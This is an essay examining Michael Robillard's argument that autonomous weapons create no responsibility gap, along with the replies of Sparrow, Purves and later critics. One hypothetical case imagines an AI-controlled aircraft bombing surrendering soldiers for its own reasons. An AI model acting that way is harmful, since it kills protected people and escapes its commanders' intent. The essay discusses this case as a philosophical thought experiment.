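# Michael Robillard's argument that there are no such things as killer robots

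## Robillard and the two objections he set out to answer

Michael Robillard is an American philosopher of military ethics and a veteran of the Iraq war. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, he argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. The title means that these weapons are not a new kind of killer that makes its own decisions yet bears no responsibility for them. Robillard does not deny that they exist or that they can kill the wrong people. If a machine cannot answer for a killing, he thinks the people who designed, programmed and deployed it should. In that case there are "no killer robots, just us", as he wrote in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017), a post for an Oxford ethics blog.

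Robillard wrote the article in reply to two papers. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could justly be held responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that such a weapon lacks moral judgement and cannot act for moral reasons. Robillard replies to both that an autonomous weapon is either a human institution in physical form or a genuine moral agent.

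### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most writers start from the US Department of Defense's definition. Its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can override it. A weapon that only attacks targets a person has already selected is semi-autonomous, even if it tracks those targets, ranks them and times the shot.

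The department revised the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023 and dropped the word "human" before "operator". This changed less than it seems, because the new edition defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue an update, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) observes that the American one is based on the human operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication.

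A fairly simple machine can meet the Pentagon's definition, but philosophers usually mean more by autonomy. For Sparrow, an autonomous agent's actions originate in the agent and reflect its own ends. He lists LOCAAS, a munition then under development for the US Air Force, among the autonomous weapons of his day. It was to search 33 square miles, identify targets such as missile launchers and choose among three warhead settings. He thinks these autonomous weapons are still morally comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. Purves and colleagues also exclude existing technology, even the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships and has an autonomous mode. It is the nearest thing they find in wide use. They mean a machine with sophisticated judgement in one narrow domain, whose decisions might baffle its makers, but which could not play chess or hold a conversation.

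Both papers therefore concern objections in principle to weapons that did not exist when the papers were written. Robillard separates these objections from what he calls contingent worries, such as unchecked proliferation or abuse by states, which better treaties or governments would reduce. An objection in principle would still apply even if the weapon worked as intended and decent people kept control of it.

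### From platoon leader to military ethicist

Robillard studied philosophy as a cadet at West Point, graduated in 2002, and led an infantry platoon of the 82nd Airborne Division in Iraq in 2003 and early 2004. He left active duty in 2007 and finished a doctorate at the University of Connecticut in 2016, with a dissertation on vulnerability and exploitation. He then went to Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, where he worked on a project about collective responsibility and global terrorism, according to the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Study's *Michael Robillard* page. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists 2016 as the start of the Oxford post, but the U.S. Naval Academy's *Dr. Michael Robillard* page lists 2017. He began a fellowship at Notre Dame in 2020 and has taught ethics at the Naval Academy since June 2025.

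He has collaborated with two of the philosophers he argues against, Jenkins and Strawser. The three edited *Who Should Die?* (2017), a collection on killing in war. He and Strawser also wrote an article and later a book, *Outsourcing Duty* (2022), on what they call the moral exploitation of soldiers. They argue that a society wrongs its soldiers when it makes them carry too much of the moral weight of its wars. Purves and colleagues cite this work and warn readers not to infer from it that machines without moral feelings should do the fighting instead.

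### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Something is causally responsible for a death if it helped to bring the death about, as a falling rock might. To be morally responsible for something is to deserve praise or blame for it. Philosophers commonly hold that a person can be blamed for an outcome only if they could have affected it (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, of the risk (the knowledge condition). Robillard relies on both conditions when he discusses the people behind a weapon. A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be morally responsible for a harm, but no one can justly be held responsible.

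Sparrow introduces the gap with an imagined case. An aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that nothing has malfunctioned and that the machine understood the situation and had a reason to attack. Perhaps it judged that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, or wanted to frighten onlookers or avenge other robots. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, but it is much less clear whom a court should charge when the machine does it.

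Sparrow thinks morality can govern war only if someone is answerable for the killing. In his view, an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility for the decision treats its enemy like vermin, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. (He developed a separate argument from respect in 2016.) The rule that fighters must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets also assumes there is somebody whose conduct it governs, and courts cannot prosecute war criminals they cannot identify. Sparrow grants that wars produce accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find a responsible person. He thinks anti-personnel mines are objectionable partly for the same reason.

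Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible. Programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

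The commanding officer looks like a better candidate, and armed forces prefer this answer. Officers already answer for artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts the comparison so long as "autonomous" means only "unpredictable". But a shell does not choose its target. If an officer's orders influence the machine without determining what it does, blaming the officer means blaming them for a decision that someone or something else made, and this becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument. Sparrow concedes that the sense in which the machine "could" choose differently must stay "somewhat mysterious". And an officer who sends a machine knowing that it may choose badly surely meets the knowledge condition for some blame, even if not for the whole of a massacre.

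The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can hold something morally responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires suffering. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up, send shocks through its damage sensors or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us. Its suffering would have to matter enough that we would feel we owed it recompense if it turned out to be innocent. Telling a victim's family that the robot had been denied oil would not be enough. A robot that met this standard would be a full moral person, and the army would have to mourn its loss as it mourns the loss of soldiers, which would remove much of the reason for using robots.

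On Sparrow's account, a machine can be too autonomous for anyone else to answer for what it does, yet not enough of a moral agent to answer for itself. He supports this by pointing to child soldiers. Children make real decisions in combat, which their commanders do not fully control, but they do not understand the moral dimensions of what they do well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow's concern is that when a child kills a civilian, nobody is responsible for that death. This would be a problem even if children were reliable fighters, and a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. The comparison is less persuasive about the commander than about the child. The commander did something wrong in sending children to fight, and a critic will dispute the claim that he is not also guilty of the particular killings.

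Sparrow expects machines to enter this region as they grow more complex, and finds it hard to imagine them becoming complex enough to leave it. Armies could stipulate that the commander is responsible for everything the machines do. Someone would then be accountable for the deaths, but officers would be punished for things they could not control.

An obvious remedy is to require a person to approve every attack. Sparrow agrees that this would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he doubts that the rule would last. Combat is getting faster, enemies can jam communications, and forces that require approval will be at a disadvantage against forces that don't. He adds that human approval may mean little when a pilot has to trust a computer's labelling of friend and foe. These predictions about military incentives could be wrong, in which case the responsibility gap would be avoidable,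 but his argument about what follows when weapons attack without human approval would be unaffected.

Robillard restates the objection in four steps:

1. To wage war ethically, we must be able to hold someone justly responsible for the harms of war.
2. We could not justly hold either the programmers or the military users of an autonomous weapon responsible for the harms it causes.
3. It is conceptually impossible to hold the weapon itself responsible.
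4. The weapon therefore creates a gap in moral responsibility, which makes it impermissible to wage war with it.

Robillard attributes this reasoning to several philosophers, but it does not match Sparrow's argument exactly. Sparrow doubts that there will ever be a responsible machine, but he declines to settle the matter and never claims that one is conceptually impossible. His argument needs only the claim that there will be none for the foreseeable future. He also exempts weapons already in service when he argues that programmers and commanders escape responsibility for weapons that select their own targets. Refuting the four steps might therefore not refute Sparrow's more guarded version.

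### Moral judgement and the right reasons

Purves and colleagues thought the philosophical arguments against autonomous weapons had often been weak, given how strongly people feel about the subject. They offered two of their own.

The first objection is that nobody can codify morality as rules that give the right answer when followed mechanically. Purves and colleagues find support for this even among philosophers who like rules. John Stuart Mill held that no rule of conduct can be written so that it never needs exceptions. W. D. Ross held that when duties conflict, a person has to study the situation and judge which duty weighs more. Following a principle well therefore takes judgement that the principle does not supply. Purves and colleagues conceive of a computer as able only to apply formal rules. It lacks whatever else judgement requires, which might be conscious experience, or the ability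 to adjust principles and intuitions against each other until they cohere. A weapon controlled by such a computer could have better sensors and faster reactions than any soldier and still make moral mistakes.

Kevin Schieman, who teaches at West Point, raises a similar difficulty about law in *LAWS and the Law* (2024). He is responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposed that machines could obey the laws of war more consistently than soldiers do because machines do not get angry or afraid. An abstract rule such as "treat people with respect" settles countless narrower questions without listing them, and Schieman thinks people underestimate how hard such a rule is to follow. But he regards this as a hard engineering problem that may be soluble. If he is right, the objection from codifiability seems contingent, because it would no longer hold once machines could follow such rules well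 enough. The objection also applies poorly to systems that learn from examples, because their programmers do not have to write the rules out.

The other objection avoids this weakness. Purves and colleagues say that even if a weapon always acted exactly as a perfectly just soldier would, its conduct would be morally deficient because it would not do the right thing *for the right reasons*. On one account they draw on, acting for a reason means having something like a belief that a consideration counts in favour of the act. On another, the consideration must strike the agent as salient. They think artificial intelligence can do neither.

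Purves and colleagues use human soldiers as examples. One is a racist who goes to fight in a just war. He attacks only legitimate targets and follows every rule, but he kills because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. Another is a sociopath who also follows the rules. He feels no hatred and takes no pleasure in killing, but he does not treat harm to others as a reason against doing anything. Purves and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about sending either man to war, even though neither does anything that a good soldier would not do. An autonomous weapon is most like the sociopath. Armies do let some sociopaths in because screening is hard, but Purves and colleagues argue that buying autonomous weapons would be more like adopting a national policy of deploying sociopaths in large numbers than accepting that a few will get through.

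Much depends here on whether a fighter's motives affect the rightness of the act or only our opinion of the fighter. Some philosophers hold that soldiers act as agents of the state and that their private intentions are irrelevant. Purves and colleagues reply that we care about a police officer's intentions even when the officer is carrying out official duties. This gives their view some support, though a person rescued by a racist officer may reasonably care more about the rescue than about the officer's motives.

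They treat the objection as *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against using the weapon but can be outweighed. They accept, for instance, that their objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians but not to an ordinary landmine, because only the first chooses whom to kill. The first might still be the better weapon, since it would spare civilians. Robillard describes Sparrow's objection as pro tanto too, but Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical unless someone can be responsible for their decisions, which sounds less open to trade-offs.

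The two papers also disagree about what the machine is like. Sparrow supposes that future weapons will act on reasons that respond to their own "desires", "beliefs" and "values", and his surrender case depends on a machine of that sort. Purves and colleagues explicitly reject this, and their argument about right reasons depends on a machine that has no such attitudes. It would be hard to apply both objections in full to the same weapon. Robillard nevertheless thinks they share the mistake of treating the weapon as making genuine decisions while denying that it could be responsible for them.

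## The argument that an autonomous weapon is either an institution or an agent

A responsibility gap appears only if neither the weapon nor the people who built and used it are responsible for the harm. Robillard thinks it is inconsistent to excuse both. The usual reason for excusing the people is that the weapon made its own decision. He thinks that if the decision really was the weapon's own, the weapon is responsible for it, and if it wasn't, this reason for excusing the people no longer applies.

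Sparrow accepts part of this reasoning. He writes in *Killer Robots* that autonomy and moral responsibility "go hand in hand", and that if we hold someone else responsible for an agent's act, we must think the agent did not perform it autonomously. But he leaves room for machines that are neither mere tools nor responsible agents, while Robillard holds that no machine falls in between. Sparrow anticipates this reply, saying that in practice we try to get rid of in-between cases by treating everything as either a mere cause or a full moral agent. He thinks child soldiers show that this is not always convincing.

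### The argument step by step

In the Oxford post, Robillard argues in roughly these steps:

1. An autonomous weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not.
2. Suppose it is not an agent, and people in the causal chain knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. Then they are responsible, each to the extent that this is true of them.
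3. Suppose it is not an agent, and no rational agent could have foreseen the harm. Then the harm was a genuine accident. Nobody is responsible for it, but nobody ought to be.
4. Suppose it is an agent. Then it is responsible in proportion to its autonomy, in the same way as any other agent in the chain.
5. So an autonomous weapon never causes a harm for which someone ought to be responsible though no one can be.

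Robillard defines an agent as something that can guide itself by moral reasons and by reasons for belief, can be responsible for what it does, and can have rights or interests. On this definition, the opening step is trivial, because anything either is an agent or isn't. In the abstract, Robillard makes the stronger claim that an autonomous weapon is either a genuine agent or a "socially-constructed institution" in physical form. This claim is not trivial, since many things, such as rocks, are neither. Robillard therefore mainly has to show that a weapon that isn't an agent is no more than the plans and decisions of the people behind it.

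### If the weapon is not an agent

Robillard treats the harms of a weapon that is not an agent as a *collective action problem*, by which he means that many people contribute to a harm and it is hard to say who is responsible and to what extent. Economists usually use the phrase differently, for cases in which everyone ends up worse off because each person pursues their own interest. In *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (2018), an essay for The New York Times, Robillard gives the Challenger disaster, the BP oil spill and global poverty as examples. It may be hard to divide the blame for the Challenger disaster among engineers, managers and officials, but we do not conclude that none of them is to blame.

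Robillard applies the control and knowledge conditions to each contributor, including the programmer who wrote the target-recognition software and the people who tested, bought or deployed the weapon.

In the Oxford post, Robillard concedes that the weapon may do something that none of these people intended. If one team trains the software on pictures of tanks, another fits a cheaper camera, and an officer uses the weapon in fog, it might attack a tractor, which all of them would have wanted to prevent. Robillard calls this an "intransitivity" between the weapon's output and the contributors' intentions. He attributes it to what each contributor doesn't know, which is a difficulty in any collective action, rather than to any autonomy in the machine.

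Dividing the blame would still be difficult. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, a post for the Naval Academy's ethics blog, Robillard (2025) suggests starting with ideas from the law of civil wrongs. One is proximate cause, which limits liability to causes closely enough connected with the harm. Another is strict liability, which can make a company pay for harm even if it was not at fault. Robillard admits that this framework is imperfect. Strict liability seems a particularly poor fit because Sparrow is asking who deserves blame, and strict liability settles only who must pay.

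Sometimes nobody in the chain could have foreseen the harm. Robillard accepts that people have then helped cause a death for which nobody is morally responsible, but he calls this kind of gap "non-problematic". The same gap arises when a truck's brakes fail in a way that no mechanic could have predicted.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller give a similar reply, which Oimann (2023) describes in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*. They compare autonomous weapons to bridges. Engineers might decide that a bridge need not survive a once-in-a-century rainstorm, because a stronger bridge would cost too much. If such a storm destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame for the deaths. This reply excuses more than Robillard's, because the engineers knew that such a storm might come and accepted the risk, whereas Robillard excuses people only for harms that no rational agent could have foreseen.

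Sparrow objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, so Robillard's reply works only if unforeseeable harms are uncommon. There is some reason to think they would be. If a type of weapon repeatedly attacked the wrong people for reasons nobody could reconstruct, officers would soon be able to foresee the risk, even if they could not predict the next such attack. They would then be to blame for taking that risk without good reason. It is harder to say whether they would be responsible for each death or only for recklessness.

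### If the weapon is an agent

If the machine's decisions are its own, Robillard holds it responsible "in direct proportion to the degree of the autonomy it possessed". The people involved are still responsible for their own part. An officer who orders a massacre and a soldier who carries it out can both be guilty, and on Robillard's view the same would be true if the soldier were a machine.

The word "proportion" complicates the choice between institution and agent, because autonomy that comes in degrees sounds more like Sparrow's spectrum than like two separate categories. Robillard could answer that a being either is or is not an agent, and that its degree of autonomy determines only its share of the responsibility.

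A machine that was an agent would also have claims on us. Robillard writes that switching it off, reprogramming it or having it fight our wars could be serious wrongs. An army that blamed the machine for a massacre could not then wipe its memory and send it out again as though it were equipment. Robillard adds that if such machines existed, morality would demand much more of us than it does now.

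Sparrow had already drawn a similar conclusion from his argument about punishment and suffering. Robillard does not mention punishment in the Oxford post. He infers directly that whoever makes their own decisions is responsible for them, and he would have to say more to persuade someone who thinks, as Sparrow does, that responsibility requires the capacity to suffer.

### Why Robillard thinks the weapon is an institution

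Robillard doubts that autonomous weapons are agents, mainly because computation does not have to take place in silicon. In the New York Times essay, he imagines a group of people carrying out by hand the exact procedure a programmer would have written into the robot. He asks whether an army that followed this plan would be any less morally problematic than the robot.

A targeting program could be printed out as a manual and carried out by clerks in an office. One clerk would record the heat in each part of an image, another would compare the shape with a chart of vehicles, and a third would add up the scores and send the order to fire if the total was high enough. None of them would need to know what the numbers mean. If they destroyed a school bus, we would ask who wrote the manual and who put the office in charge of a gun. Nobody would suppose that a new being had made the decision. Robillard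 thinks we should ask the same questions about the robot. In the Oxford post, he writes that it does not matter morally whether the procedure is carried out by software or "an office building full of workers".

In his master's thesis, *Persons, war, and structures*, Robillard (2011) had already argued that just war theory focuses too much on individuals and that some battlefield harms need a structural account instead. He similarly advises that after a harm involving autonomous weapons, we should examine how the organisation that produced the harm works.

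The comparison with an office leaves out the fact that clerks are people. One of them might notice the children on the bus and refuse to pass on the number, and a clerk who noticed and said nothing would share the blame. When software does the work, nobody is there to notice or refuse. The thought experiment gives good reason to doubt that following a procedure turns an office or a computer into a new agent, but it does not show that as many people are responsible for the robot's killings as for the office's.

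The claim is also easier to accept for a program that somebody wrote line by line than for one that learns. Robillard knows that AI experts worry most about learning machines, and that some people think agency could emerge from their complexity. He is sceptical of this in the New York Times essay. In the Oxford post he is "more than happy to concede" that he could be wrong, and that something about the learning algorithms might make the machine's decisions truly its own. But in that case, he says, the machine would be a genuine agent and not "some weird moral chimera" to which our ordinary ideas of responsibility do not apply. So he can deny that there is a responsibility gap without settling whether learning machines are agents.

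### Sparrow's surrender case

If Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, is not an agent, then part of his description of it must be wrong. The aircraft ran a procedure, and could not have taken revenge or decided that prisoners were too much trouble. We have to ask about the people behind it. If the program gave weight to the burden of guarding prisoners, someone chose that objective, or chose a training method that might produce it. We also have to ask whether anyone tested the software on surrendering troops and, if nobody did, whether the officer knew.

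By Robillard's standard, each person's responsibility depends on the answers. If no one could have foreseen the bombing, it would be an accident, like a bomb falling from a faulty rack. That would be hard to believe here, because soldiers have always surrendered, and anyone who builds an armed aircraft ought to expect surrenders.

If the aircraft is an agent, Sparrow's description can be correct. It understood the situation, had its reasons and killed the soldiers anyway, so on Robillard's view it is the war criminal. The officer may also be guilty, for instance if they encouraged the attack or ignored warnings about it. The army would also have to consider its treatment of the aircraft, including whether it should have sent an agent to war and whether it may now erase that agent.

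Sparrow describes the machine as having reasons in the full sense but denies that it is responsible. In his abstract, Robillard calls this combination incoherent because it presents the weapon as "somehow making genuine decisions" for which it bears no responsibility. Sparrow could reply that child soldiers also act for reasons but may not deserve punishment. To rule out this middle position, Robillard needs to explain why a machine could not be like them.

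### Moral judgement and the right reasons

Robillard makes the same charge of incoherence against Purves and colleagues. They deny that a machine has anything like beliefs, so they seem not to treat it as an agent. But they also say that an autonomous landmine would choose whom to kill, and compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier. The sociopath disturbs us because he is a person and we think people should care about the harm they do.

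Robillard's disjunction suggests an answer to the objection about right reasons. If the weapon is an institution in physical form, it has no motives of its own. The motives that matter are those of the people who design and deploy it, and these can be good. If the weapon is an agent, it can by definition guide itself by moral reasons. It might still act for bad reasons, but so might a human soldier, so this possibility is not an objection in principle to using machines.

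The objection that nobody can reduce morality to rules gets a similar answer. A machine that was an agent would have the judgement that Purves and colleagues think a computer lacks. An institution follows rules written by people, who use their own judgement when they write them and when they decide where the weapon may operate. Armies already give soldiers written rules of engagement, which cannot cover every situation either.

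The argument explains whose judgement is at work better than it deals with the danger of mistakes. A weapon that applies fixed rules in an unexpected situation may kill someone whom a soldier on the spot would have spared, and knowing whom to blame would be little comfort. Robillard could say that this worry is contingent, since it depends on how often the rules fail. Purves and colleagues would probably disagree, because they think the rules will always get some cases wrong.

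### Why he calls the middle position dangerous

Robillard thinks that belief in a responsibility gap is dangerous as well as mistaken, because it distracts us from what we ought to investigate. If autonomous weapons are agents, we may be seriously wronging them, and we will not notice if we assume that they cannot be responsible or have rights. If they are not agents, people should respond to every unexpected harm by looking for an explanation in their own decisions and those of their colleagues, so that they can prevent it from happening again. A programmer who thinks the weapon's actions have nothing to do with human decisions has no reason to look for such an explanation.

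This is partly a prediction about how engineers and officers would behave, and Robillard cites no evidence for it in the post. It also depends on what people conclude from the gap. Sparrow concludes that armies should not deploy the weapons, and an engineer he convinced would presumably refuse to build them. The danger is greater if armies deploy the weapons anyway and their staff remember only that nobody is responsible. That could well happen, but it would be a reason to discuss the gap carefully, not evidence that the gap does not exist.

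### The 2025 restatement

In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, Robillard restates his argument in six steps and calls it a disjunctive syllogism. That term normally means an argument that rules out one of two options to establish the other, but Robillard rules out neither. He argues that there is no gap if the weapon is "an actual autonomous agent and decision-maker" and no gap if it isn't, which logicians would call a proof by cases.

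Robillard now states as a separate step that the two options are the only places where responsibility could lie. He also gives a separate step to the claim that a machine that really made decisions would have rights, or at least interests that deserve our moral concern. He no longer mentions accidents in the numbered steps, where he writes that if the weapon is not an agent, responsibility "necessarily" falls back on its designers, implementers and users. The 2017 version is more careful on this point, since the post allows for genuine accidents only after the numbered steps.

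His own answer to the question in the title is "decidedly 'no'". He believes that no AI program will ever be conscious, however powerful it is, and he thinks that talk of neural networks, complexity or emergence explains consciousness no better than talk of magic. This view is firmer than the one he took in 2017, and it makes consciousness central, which it was not in his earlier definition of an agent. The argument is not strong, because brains produce consciousness even though nobody has fully explained how. But Robillard again adds that if he is wrong, the conscious machine would be responsible for what it did and would have rights or interests, so there would still be no gap.

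He also says that a weapon that was not a decision-maker would have no rights or interests. This does not follow, because a mouse has an interest in not being hurt even though it is not morally responsible for anything. A machine that could suffer but could not weigh moral reasons would fit neither of his descriptions.

Robillard places responsibility on humans alone only if the machine is not an agent, and even then he makes an exception for genuine accidents. If the machine is an agent, it is responsible for its own decisions. Because Robillard doubts that machines are agents, other writers sometimes present him as holding that responsibility always stays with humans. Oimann reports his disjunction accurately in a footnote, but attaches it to a passage about people who regard autonomous weapons as tools for which humans bear full responsibility. Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for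 Killer Robots* (2019) cites him for the view that responsibility might be shared. Both leave out the condition that the machine is not an agent.

In the 2025 post, Robillard also objects to phrases such as "out-of-the-loop" and "fully autonomous", which he thinks imply a responsibility gap. He attributes these phrases to Defense Department policy as well as to the wider debate. He worries that people who build and use the weapons will believe they are "off the hook". He would rather they saw themselves, like doctors and lawyers, as professionals with grave responsibilities.

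Robillard gives little support for the charge against the department. He takes the two phrases from a law review article and a note from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, not from the department's directive. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by whether an operator intervenes after activation, which does not imply that nobody is to blame. In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the department, made a point close to Robillard's. As Oimann notes, it said that there are no fully autonomous systems, just as there are no fully autonomous sailors or marines.

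## Objections to the argument and how far it meets them

Robillard's argument could fail in two ways. Some machines may be neither institutions in physical form nor moral agents, in which case his two options do not cover everything. Or the people behind a weapon may escape blame for a harm that was not an accident.

Few of the philosophers who cite Robillard discuss his argument at length. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins answer it most directly, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020). Purves and Jenkins also co-wrote one of the two papers Robillard criticised. Sparrow does not seem to have published a reply.

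### Animals, children and machines

A machine might be neither an institution in physical form nor a moral agent in Robillard's sense, just as a police dog is neither. When such a dog bites a bystander, it acts on its own desire to chase someone it saw running, and nobody wrote that decision down beforehand.

Skerker and colleagues explain how this can happen by dividing moral agency into separate abilities. To be capable of responsibility at all, a being must act on purpose, understand roughly how its actions affect others and respond to reasons. To bear duties, it must also have interests of its own that matter morally, appreciate the rights of others and judge when those rights require it to hold back. They think dogs, children, patients with violent hallucinations and sadistic killers all lack at least one of the abilities needed to bear duties.

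Robillard says that an agent is responsible in proportion to its autonomy. If autonomy means acting without outside direction, this wrongly implies that a trained dog that bites someone deserves blame, since it has a good deal of autonomy in that sense. He must mean the ability to guide oneself by moral reasons. The dog lacks that ability, so it is not an agent, and we should look at what its handler did. Oimann reports that the philosopher Sebastian Köhler compares artificial intelligence to police dogs and racehorses in this way. A handler who neglected the training is to blame for the bite, but if the handler took every reasonable precaution, the bite was an accident.

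So the dog is a counterexample to Robillard's two options, but it does not create a responsibility gap. To deny the gap, he needs only the trivial division between moral agents and everything else.

Children are a harder case because they have some grasp of moral reasons. Suppose a twelve-year-old soldier shoots a prisoner and deserves a fifth of the blame that an adult would. The other four fifths need not fall on someone else because, as Oimann points out, there is no fixed amount of responsibility for an outcome to be divided up. The commander can be wholly to blame for arming the child even though the child is slightly to blame for the shooting.

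Sparrow might answer that the arithmetic does not matter, because nobody deserves the blame that usually goes with a deliberate killing. Robillard could accept this and deny that anyone ought to deserve it. When someone kills during a psychotic episode that nobody could have predicted, we do not usually think that someone must be guilty of murder. But if an army deliberately sent people prone to psychotic episodes into battle, we would blame its leaders for what they could foresee.

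A further question is whether a weapon could be more like a dog or a child than a printed manual. Skerker and colleagues agree that simple weapons are mere tools, but they are interested in a future weapon that recognises surrender, follows the laws of war and behaves as a responsible soldier would. An anonymous referee raised a dilemma much like Robillard's, arguing that a weapon able to follow the moral rules of war must have the capacities of a moral agent, while one that can't is only a tool somebody uses to kill.

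They answer by distinguishing three kinds of mistake. A soldier may take a camera for a gun, may see correctly but react a moment too late, or may know all the facts and weigh them wrongly. A machine that made far fewer mistakes of perception and reaction could obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, even if it had no moral judgement.

This seems right, but it shows only that good conduct does not prove moral agency, not that the machine chooses its targets in some sense that a heat-seeking missile doesn't. Robillard can say that a machine with excellent sensors and no understanding is still carrying out other people's plans. To put the weapon somewhere between a tool and an agent, Skerker and colleagues need to explain what makes its choice of target its own. A dog's choice is its own because the dog wants something, but they doubt that a machine could feel anything at all,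 so they can't easily say the same of the weapon.

### Institutions that are themselves agents

Robillard treats "institution" and "agent" as alternatives, but some philosophers think an institution can also be an agent. Suppose three officers decide on air strikes by voting separately on whether a building is a military target and whether it is free of civilians. Their rules require a strike if a majority says yes to each question. The first officer says yes to both. The second thinks the building is military but has civilians inside. The third thinks it is free of civilians but not military. Each question gets two yes votes out of three, so the unit attacks, although two of its three officers believe it shouldn't.

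Cases like this suggest that a group's decision is not always simply the sum of its members' decisions. Oimann cites Christian List among those who argue that groups can be responsible moral agents, but she notes that others deny that groups are agents or grant them only minimal agency.

If List is right, Robillard's two options overlap. This would not create a responsibility gap, because the group would be responsible. Oimann makes the same point about the problem of many hands, in which it seems fair to blame an organisation but not any of its members. But Robillard could no longer assume that blame for an institution's actions falls on individuals. His "just us" might mean the air force but none of its members. He would also have to change his definition of an agent, which includes being able to have rights or interests, because few people think we could wrong an air force by reorganising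 it.

His best reply is probably that the officers remain responsible whatever we say about the unit. They could see that their voting rule might produce attacks most of them opposed, and the two who thought this attack was wrong could have said so. A robot weapon is also an odd candidate for group agency because it contains no people, whereas a corporation, as Seumas Miller (2025) observes in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consists partly of people whose actions make up what the corporation does.

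### Control over a risk

Sparrow excuses the commanding officer because the officer does not control what the weapon attacks. Himmelreich, who mentions Robillard only in a footnote, disagrees about what control requires. He says a commander controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and the outcome would not come about without that order.

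Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region and it bombs a particular truck. The commander controlled whether the weapon might bomb anything there at all, but not whether it bombed that truck, since in slightly different circumstances the same order might have led it to another truck or to none. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who switches on a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer's lack of control over which victim dies is no excuse.

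Himmelreich concludes that the commander is responsible for imposing a risk, but not for the bombing of that particular truck. He also uses "responsible" to mean something weaker than blameworthy. If a mountain rescue commander orders a dangerous rescue and a ranger dies, the commander must answer for the decision, even if it was right. Sparrow was asking who deserves blame for the deaths, so Himmelreich answers only part of the question. To show that the commander is to blame, Robillard has to add that the risk was unreasonable and that the commander knew or should have known this. Himmelreich mostly sets the knowledge condition aside, though he thinks any commander can foresee that a weapon will sometimes choose the wrong target.

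Himmelreich's argument also helps Robillard. Himmelreich assumes that autonomous weapons can form intentions and make decisions but cannot be responsible for them, the middle position that Robillard calls incoherent. Himmelreich still thinks that a commander has enough control to be responsible. If he is right, Robillard could give up the claim that nothing falls between an institution and a moral agent, and still deny that there is a responsibility gap.

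### When nobody was careless

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, comes closer to Robillard's own reasoning. He imagines an engineer who, working alone, builds a highly autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict. She sends it out without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's autonomy clearly does not excuse her. Königs notes that Robillard uses a similar example.

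Königs infers that a responsibility gap can arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. For there to be a gap, he argues, a machine's autonomy would have to excuse behaviour that is not negligent, reckless or malicious, but that we would blame if an ordinary machine had caused the harm. He thinks that people who believe in responsibility gaps have not said what this behaviour could be.

In his footnotes, Königs lists Robillard among those who deny that responsibility gaps occur. Königs himself allows that there may be some, but thinks they would be harmless. Sparrow had warned that armies would fight more brutally if nobody could be prosecuted for war crimes. Königs replies that careless and malicious people would still face blame, claims for damages and punishment, so they would have as much reason as before to take care.

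Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that this compromise is unstable, because nobody who understands the term "responsibility gap" can accept that such gaps exist and not mind. The dispute is partly about the word "gap". If a gap by definition involves someone who ought to be responsible, Königs should say that there aren't any, as he admits in a note. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, do deny that there are gaps. They hold that a harm is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators, and that the real problem is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. Robillard must answer that question too, because he can't tell an accident from negligence without knowing how much risk an army may reasonably take.

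### Many contributors

Königs deliberately gives the vehicle a single maker to avoid the problem of many hands, but real weapons have thousands of makers. An unsigned comment beneath Robillard's Oxford post raises this problem. The commenter describes one group of people who make a weapon able to learn and another who program it to fire on the basis of what it has learned. Neither step is enough to cause the harm, and the link between any one person's work and the result may be very thin. The commenter grants that there may be no gap in principle, but thinks there could still be an "epistemic and practical responsibility gap", which probably matters more to the public.

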